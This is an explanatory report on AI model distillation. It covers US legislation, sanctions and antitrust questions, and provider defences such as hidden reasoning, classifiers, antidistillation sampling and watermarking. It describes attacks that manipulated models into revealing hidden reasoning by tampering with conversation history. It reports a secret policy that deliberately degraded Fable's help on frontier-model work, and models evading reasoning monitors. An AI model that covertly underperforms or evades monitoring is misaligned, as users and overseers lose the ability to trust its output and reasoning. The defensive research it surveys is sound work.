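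The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unclear whether that version included Huizenga's amendment. By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House and Senate must agree on one text before the President can sign it, and they had not done so by 17 November.

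H.R. 8283 had no opponents in committee, but its supporters have tied it to more controversial proposals. The *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) from FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Washington think tank FDD, asks Congress to pass it together with tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. On the other side, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) calls for a defence bill that protects American technology without harming the chip industry. A dispute about chips could therefore block the provisions on distillation, even if nobody objects to them.

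A smaller bill from October might be easier to pass. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defence. One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary, so the bill would help providers defend themselves but wouldn't punish anyone.

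Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### The House report and the Entity List

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the report of the investigation they had begun in April. A committee report can't bind companies or agencies, but it can shape the bills that follow. This one groups its recommendations under five headings:

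- building American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models
- finding out which models American organisations are running
- sharing threat information and strengthening defences
- imposing costs on "illicit extraction"
- setting lasting rules and working with allies

The recommendation on imposing costs takes up about one page, compared with about five on information and defences.

The committees are at least as worried about American dependence on Chinese models as about copying. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download it, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name. The committees also found that the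 United States has no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance, a gap that punishing Chinese developers wouldn't close.

It also would not address their finding that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A Chinese developer that buys data openly from an American supplier does not need false accounts.

Two of the developers that Anthropic accuses were on the Entity List before the accusations. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over military modernisation. It is unclear whether the department has listed any company for distillation itself. In late November the committees were still recommending that the government impose penalties.

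### Why defences may not be enough

Supporters of penalties argue that a provider's defences don't take away what a distiller has already gained. When Anthropic bans an account, the company behind it keeps the answers it has collected and can open another. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from such campaigns and lose very little, and that only the government can change this. FDD Action wants penalties that make distillation campaigns "cost more than they yield".

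The sums involved support the argument, since even the largest campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost only an estimated $7.6 million at list prices. Losing access to American chips, customers or banks might deter a company from running such a campaign, but a price rise or a wave of account bans would make little difference.

FDD Action (2026) also presents H.R. 8283 as closing a loophole in the export controls on chips, because a company can distil a closed American model instead of training its own. This argument exaggerates what distillation can do, because the company still needs many chips to train a strong base model.

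Penalties can only discourage future campaigns, because they can't undo training that has already happened. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K3, freezing the company's property wouldn't remove that training from the model or from the copies people have downloaded.

Zhipu's case is discouraging on this point, though it isn't a fair test of a penalty for distillation. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 17 months when, according to Anthropic, it was distilling Claude. The listing evidently didn't prevent it from training a powerful model or make it cautious about American providers' rules. But Zhipu was listed for another reason, so stopping distillation would not have got it off the list, and a company that has already been punished has less to lose. A threat might work better on a company that isn't yet listed.

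The penalty would also be more effective against some companies than others. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud business abroad, and could lose a lot if banks and customers had to avoid it. DeepSeek, which gives its models away, probably owns little in the United States that the government could freeze. The harm to a company would depend more on its foreign business than on how much it had distilled.

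### The cost to American companies

Just Security supports penalties but takes industry's objections seriously. If the Commerce Department added Moonshot or Alibaba to the Entity List, American cloud providers and services that resell access to models would have to screen customers for links to the company and its affiliates. The bill extends the Entity List vote to any affiliate at least 50% owned by a distiller, which would make evasion through subsidiaries harder but screening more laborious.

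Freezing property would affect payments, hosting and licences. Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI. If the President blocked Moonshot's property, Fireworks would probably have to stop paying Moonshot for its commercial licence unless the Treasury made an exception. The effect on a company that had only downloaded the weights under an open licence is less clear. It might have no contract with Moonshot and owe it no money, but its product would still contain Moonshot's work.

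Just Security proposes limiting the damage with transition periods and general licences (standing exceptions for particular kinds of business). These could protect a company like Cursor, but every exception also lets the Chinese developer keep some of its American customers.

Penalties on named companies may also miss some of those who benefit. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, argues that abilities taken from American models spread to other Chinese labs through open-weight releases and published techniques. A lab that trains on Kimi K3's answers could benefit from Claude without sending Anthropic a request, and it would be hard to justify punishing that lab for Moonshot's false accounts.

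### Defining the offence

H.R. 8283 covers the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". At least one of three conditions must also apply: the requests get around access controls, come through fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model in this way.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues that federal sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of use. These are private contracts that differ between providers, change often, and can prohibit conduct that poses little security risk. If sanctions depended on them, OpenAI could widen what the government can punish by banning more uses. Maldonado wants Congress to allow sanctions only for conduct that involves both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort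 to extract a model's capabilities.

The two definitions give different results for some of the known cases. Only foreigners can face the bill's penalties, and the table is based on the assumption that the narrower version would keep that rule.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | Maldonado's definition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek opening accounts under aliases, as OpenAI alleges | Covered | Covered |
| xAI distilling OpenAI's models | Not covered, because xAI is American | Not covered |
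| Stanford's Alpaca | Not covered, because Stanford is American | Not covered |
| The same project at a Canadian university | Probably covered, for breaking OpenAI's terms | Not covered, because nobody used false accounts |
| Moonshot training on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b | Not covered, because the model isn't closed | Not covered |
| A company buying other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did | Unclear, because the buyer sent no requests | Probably not covered |

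Although the bill is aimed at China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out or attempts such extraction, wherever they are, so it could cover the Canadian university. The government would be unlikely to sanction a friendly country's students, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against the project. Maldonado therefore wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

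The narrower definition avoids this problem, but it would let a developer buy the same text from a data vendor without risk. Congress could extend it to anyone who knowingly buys answers that someone else collected through fraud.

Purpose is also hard to prove. The bill lets officials infer it from the volume, pattern and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in February 2026, although testing a model can produce similar traffic. The bill partly avoids this problem by covering efforts to "develop" or "improve" a model as well as to train one, so a company that said it had used Claude only to check its own model's answers might be admitting the offence.

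Maldonado also objects to the standard of evidence for the public list, which would probably rest on AI companies' own disclosures. The bill bars the government from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission, so a Chinese company could be listed because of a competitor's records that it can't see. Maldonado proposes that each listing come with a public summary of the evidence that keeps the sources secret. The joint advisory of September 2026 is a good argument for this, since outsiders could find the errors in its dates only because the agencies had named particular models and periods.

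The Defense Department's own plans could make the American position awkward. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of requests relevant to military operations. Those refusals give the department a reason to train models that would answer such requests. Maldonado considers such training entirely different from fraud, because the department would be using models it had lawfully bought or licensed, but wants Congress to make the distinction explicit.

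### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Resellers often target several American models at once, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could catch more of them by comparing records. A list of suspicious accounts from one company could help another find the same customer within hours. But competitors who exchange information risk being accused of collusion. The three companies have shared some information through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that this sharing remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

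The Just Security article argues that narrow cooperation against distillation would probably be legal already, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until someone confirms this. Its writer works at the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. The same two agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they declared that antitrust law shouldn't be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress put a similar protection into law the following year.

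H.R. 8283 would set up a confidential channel for companies to report distillation to the Commerce Department. It doesn't cover companies sharing information about distillation with each other. The White House promises to help with that in NSTM-4, but a memorandum can't change antitrust law or protect a company from a private lawsuit.

### Beijing's position

Beijing says that distillation is standard practice and that it would answer American sanctions with countermeasures. Kratsios also accepts legitimate distillation, so the two governments agree more than their statements suggest. Their disagreement is over whether Chinese companies used false accounts and resellers to get around American providers' rules. China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the accusation that the companies distilled American models at all.

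China has ways to retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs partly by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has also considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced AI models. That would hurt American companies that build on those models, though they would still have any weights they had already downloaded. It would also conflict with the Chinese government's aim of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

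American and Chinese officials discussed the dispute in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side was open to acting on proven theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete. Such theft may be hard to prove. Anthropic and the US agencies would have to share records they have so far kept secret, some of which would show Chinese developers how to avoid detection. They would also have to say what property was stolen, and even American law may not treat a model's answers as anyone's property. Chinese officials could therefore offer to punish proven theft without committing to do much about distillation.

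The two governments would find it easier to reach an agreement about false accounts and stolen payment cards, because they wouldn't have to settle who owns a model's answers. It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed distillation when they met in September and November 2026.

Just Security argues that the President should be free to decide whether to impose sanctions, so that he could withhold them if Chinese developers ended their campaigns, gave up their networks of false accounts and made commitments that the United States could verify. Verification would be difficult because providers would see less suspicious traffic whether the developers kept their word or got better at hiding it.

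## How companies try to make their models harder to copy

While Congress and the two governments work out their positions, American developers have to protect their models themselves. This is difficult because every useful answer could also be used to train another model. Customers pay for help with tasks such as fixing a program, so a company can't refuse these requests as it would a request for help with a nerve agent. After it sends the repaired program, the company can't see whether the customer uses it or trains a model on it.

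A provider can still make distillation slower, more expensive or less rewarding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get. Some defences limit that number, while others make each output less useful for training.

### Checking customers and spotting campaigns

A provider can check customers' identities before selling them access. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter verification of educational and research accounts. But identity checks work better against people using false names than against resellers with genuine documents, and strict checks also turn away students and small firms.

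Providers therefore also look for accounts that behave alike. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes one such case. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, so the campaign may have run for weeks before the company stopped it.

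OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in total, often less than two hours after a campaign began. These counts are poor evidence of success because distillers can replace accounts cheaply. The speed of closure matters more. At the peak rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, about 850 exchanges per account per day, an account would collect only about 70 in two hours. But an account that sends six requests a day, like those that relayed Moonshot's traffic, would be hard to spot in that time.

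### What hiding the reasoning is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested how well hiding their models' reasoning traces protects against copying. Anthropic trained some student models on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces and others on summaries of them, then tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software. Students trained on the full traces scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许 (Xu).

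OpenAI made a similar comparison on programming and defensive security tasks for its report of 20 November 2026, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It fine-tuned some student models on exact traces and others on high-level summaries, then gave them all a short round of reinforcement learning. This extra round made the test more realistic, because a developer would normally train a student further. The students trained on exact traces still did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), which gives no scores.

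Still, 71.8% is a high score for student models trained only on summaries. How well the summaries protected the original model depends on what the students scored before training. If they could already solve 70% of the problems, they gained almost nothing from the summaries, but if they started at 40%, they gained most of what they would have from the full traces.

Withholding Claude's reasoning traces isn't enough to protect them, because customers' programs hold an encrypted copy. With each new request, a program sends back the whole conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, so that Claude can continue from there. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, distillers tampered with earlier parts of conversations to get at the reasoning.

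Newer Claude models use earlier reasoning only if nothing before it in the conversation has changed. Otherwise the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the reasoning. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, the rule applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. Several of the newest models also accept reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a distiller to move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. OpenAI's API also drops reasoning when someone has edited an earlier message, and classifiers check what the model sends to outside tools for leaks, according to O'Shei.

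### Anthropic's October results

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes Anthropic as counting "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell 10- to 100-fold, so the figure doesn't show a similar fall in finished answers or grades.

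Besides the access rules, Anthropic credits stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and a two-stage classifier that recognises such attempts. It says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers had extracted. Those estimates leave out any extraction it doesn't recognise, so they would fall if distillers got better at hiding, even if they were extracting as much as before. The range is also very wide. Suppose a distiller used to collect 20 billion reasoning tokens, as many as in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. A 90% cut would leave enough for about 370,000 examples as long as those DeepSeek used to distil R1, and a 99% cut would leave enough for about 37,000. Even 37,000 is far more than the 1,000 that the s1 team used.

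Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the defences together, and doesn't know how long the results will last. The best outside evidence that the defences work is the anonymous accounts of delays at Z.AI and Moonshot, which came later in the autumn.

Anthropic says its defences have also cost it "meaningful" revenue, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. That is far more than the 302 billion tokens estimated earlier for Alibaba's largest campaign, which assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange. Either the exchanges were much longer, as Lambert assumed, or distillers kept sending requests that Anthropic refused. As 许 reports, Anthropic admits that doing nothing would be easier for a provider, because distillers are paying customers. It also wants other providers to adopt similar defences,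 since distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model, as Moonshot reportedly did.

### The price for honest developers

A false-positive rate of 0.1% can matter for agents because they send many requests. If errors were random and occurred at exactly that rate, an agent that needed 200 requests for a task would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The true rate is lower, and the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a few developers may see most of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so developers may pay for requests that Claude never answered.

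Preserved thinking affects more people, because ordinary programs also edit earlier parts of conversations. They update the date in their instructions, shorten old search results, or summarise a long session to save tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for these methods, but developers have to rewrite their code to use them. If they have the API drop the reasoning instead, Claude may use significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Preserved thinking*, warns that on models where the rule applies only to new accounts, a developer who sells tools and has an old account may see no error while customers with new accounts do.

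### OpenAI's extraction test

OpenAI measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded, but not how much data distillers took. Its internal test used six attack models, according to DoNews. The last two columns of the table show the average number of attempts needed for 1,000 successes, assuming each attempt is equally likely to succeed.

| Reasoning from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per 1,000 successes, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts per 1,000 successes, GPT-6.2 Astra |
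|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 500,000 |
| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 | 111,000 |

More than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning in GPT-6 Astra worked, so hiding the reasoning had protected it poorly. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to resist such attacks, added classifiers for requests and replies, and isolated sessions from one another. The test measures the combined effect of these changes. A low success rate also helps staff spot coordinated accounts, because hundreds of thousands of failed attempts are much easier to notice than 2,000 mostly successful ones.

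But OpenAI designed both the attacks and the defences. The 0.2% rate is good evidence that it has blocked the methods it knew about. A real distiller will look for others, and the test doesn't measure how well the model would resist those.

### Giving suspected distillers a different answer

A provider can also answer suspicious requests with a weaker model, which gives a distiller worse outputs to train on. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that its classifiers flagged as distillation, and it told users when this happened, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The notice lets honest users who are flagged by mistake know why their answers are worse.

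Anthropic also made Fable secretly less effective when users asked for help developing frontier models, for example with designing training infrastructure. Its documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), expressly distinguishes this from the visible treatment of distillation. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It reversed the policy within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and WinBuzzer (2026) quotes its apology: "We made the wrong trade-off". Keeping a safeguard secret makes it harder to evade, but customers who get a bad answer can't be sure whether the model made a mistake or was deliberately made less effective.

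### Traces that make the student worse

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a subtler way of altering text. The aim is for a teacher model to write reasoning traces that still lead to good answers but harm any student model trained on them. Random mistakes wouldn't work, since students learn almost as much from wrong solutions as from correct ones.

A provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so the method uses a small stand-in, called the proxy. For each token $x$ the teacher might write next, the method asks how the proxy's error $\ell$ on some task would change after one small training step on that token:

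$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A positive $\Delta$ means that the token would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's normal probability, $\tau$ the temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the poisoning. In the earlier tea example, "cup" had a score of 5, "mug" a 3 and "bucket" a 1. If learning "mug" would harm the student and $\lambda\Delta$ adds 2 to its score, "mug" becomes as likely as "cup", at about 50% each. "Bucket" stays below 1%, because the teacher still avoids words it finds implausible.

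Computing $\Delta$ separately for every word in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead work out once which change to the proxy's parameters increases its error fastest, $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, and keep a second copy of the proxy moved slightly in that direction:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The second copy is a little worse at the task. The method favours tokens to which this copy gives a higher probability than the original does, and it requires only two extra runs of a small model per token.

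In the experiment, the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, so the poison had to work on a different kind of model from the one it was designed for. The student did worse after training on the teacher's traces than before, while the teacher still got about 70% of maths problems right. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's text more random, did as much damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

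The defence still makes the teacher much less useful. At a weaker setting, the teacher scored 82.0% and a sample trace was close to normal. At a stronger setting, it scored 70.8%, and a trace about a painter's sales began with a string of unrelated words and a refusal to help, though the final answer was correct. Few customers would pay for output like this. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that a defence has to keep traces fluent and usable as well as preserve the teacher's accuracy. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, also try to make the poisoning harder to detect.

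A more serious problem is that the damage to the copy may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and combined distillation with reinforcement learning in a student a third of that size. It concluded that reinforcement learning easily undoes the defense. The models are tiny, but companies that build flagship models also use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so the defense might do little more than add to their computing time.

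### Marking the text

A provider that can't stop distillation may still want to prove that it happened. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting a teacher model's reasoning traces after the model has produced them. The rewriting can either make the traces less useful for training a student model or add a watermark that helps show the student was trained on them.

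Suppose a watermark uses a secret key to determine which of two equally good wordings the teacher favors. A customer reading a single answer would not notice the pattern. A model that was not trained on the marked text should pick the favored wording half the time. If a suspected student picks it in 52% of 10,000 independent choices, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

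This would be much better evidence than a model calling itself Claude, but it still wouldn't show how the text reached the student model's developer.

### What customers and researchers lose

Customers use reasoning traces to check what an agent is doing. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and that the text, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent's reasoning may reveal a misunderstanding before it deletes the wrong files. Without the traces, customers can still inspect and limit the agent's actions, but they may have less time to step in.

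OpenAI's own practice supports the objection. The company reads its models' reasoning to monitor them and calls preserving that ability a core goal of its research, although it found that its Astra models could evade the monitors when told to. It doesn't let customers make the same check, even though they run the agents on their own systems.

A compromise may be possible. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that removes the passages in which a model talks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the rewritten reasoning, but the changes consistently disrupted distillation in student models of different sizes. However, the self-talk may be the most useful part for someone overseeing an agent, because doubts and changes of plan are likely to appear there.

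Outside researchers also lose access when a model's safeguards pass their requests to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Fable's safeguards passed some tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable's overall score was 22.0%, just behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%, but its score on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. According to the article, the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable directly. The diversions may have been unrelated to distillation, but distillation classifiers create the same difficulty because benchmarks, like distillation, consist of many structured requests.

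Researchers who study reasoning itself have fewer alternatives. A university group that wants a strong model's full reasoning traces, as the s1 team did, now has good reason to use open-weight models like R1 and Qwen. American companies that hide their models' reasoning may therefore push academic research towards the Chinese developers they accuse of copying them.
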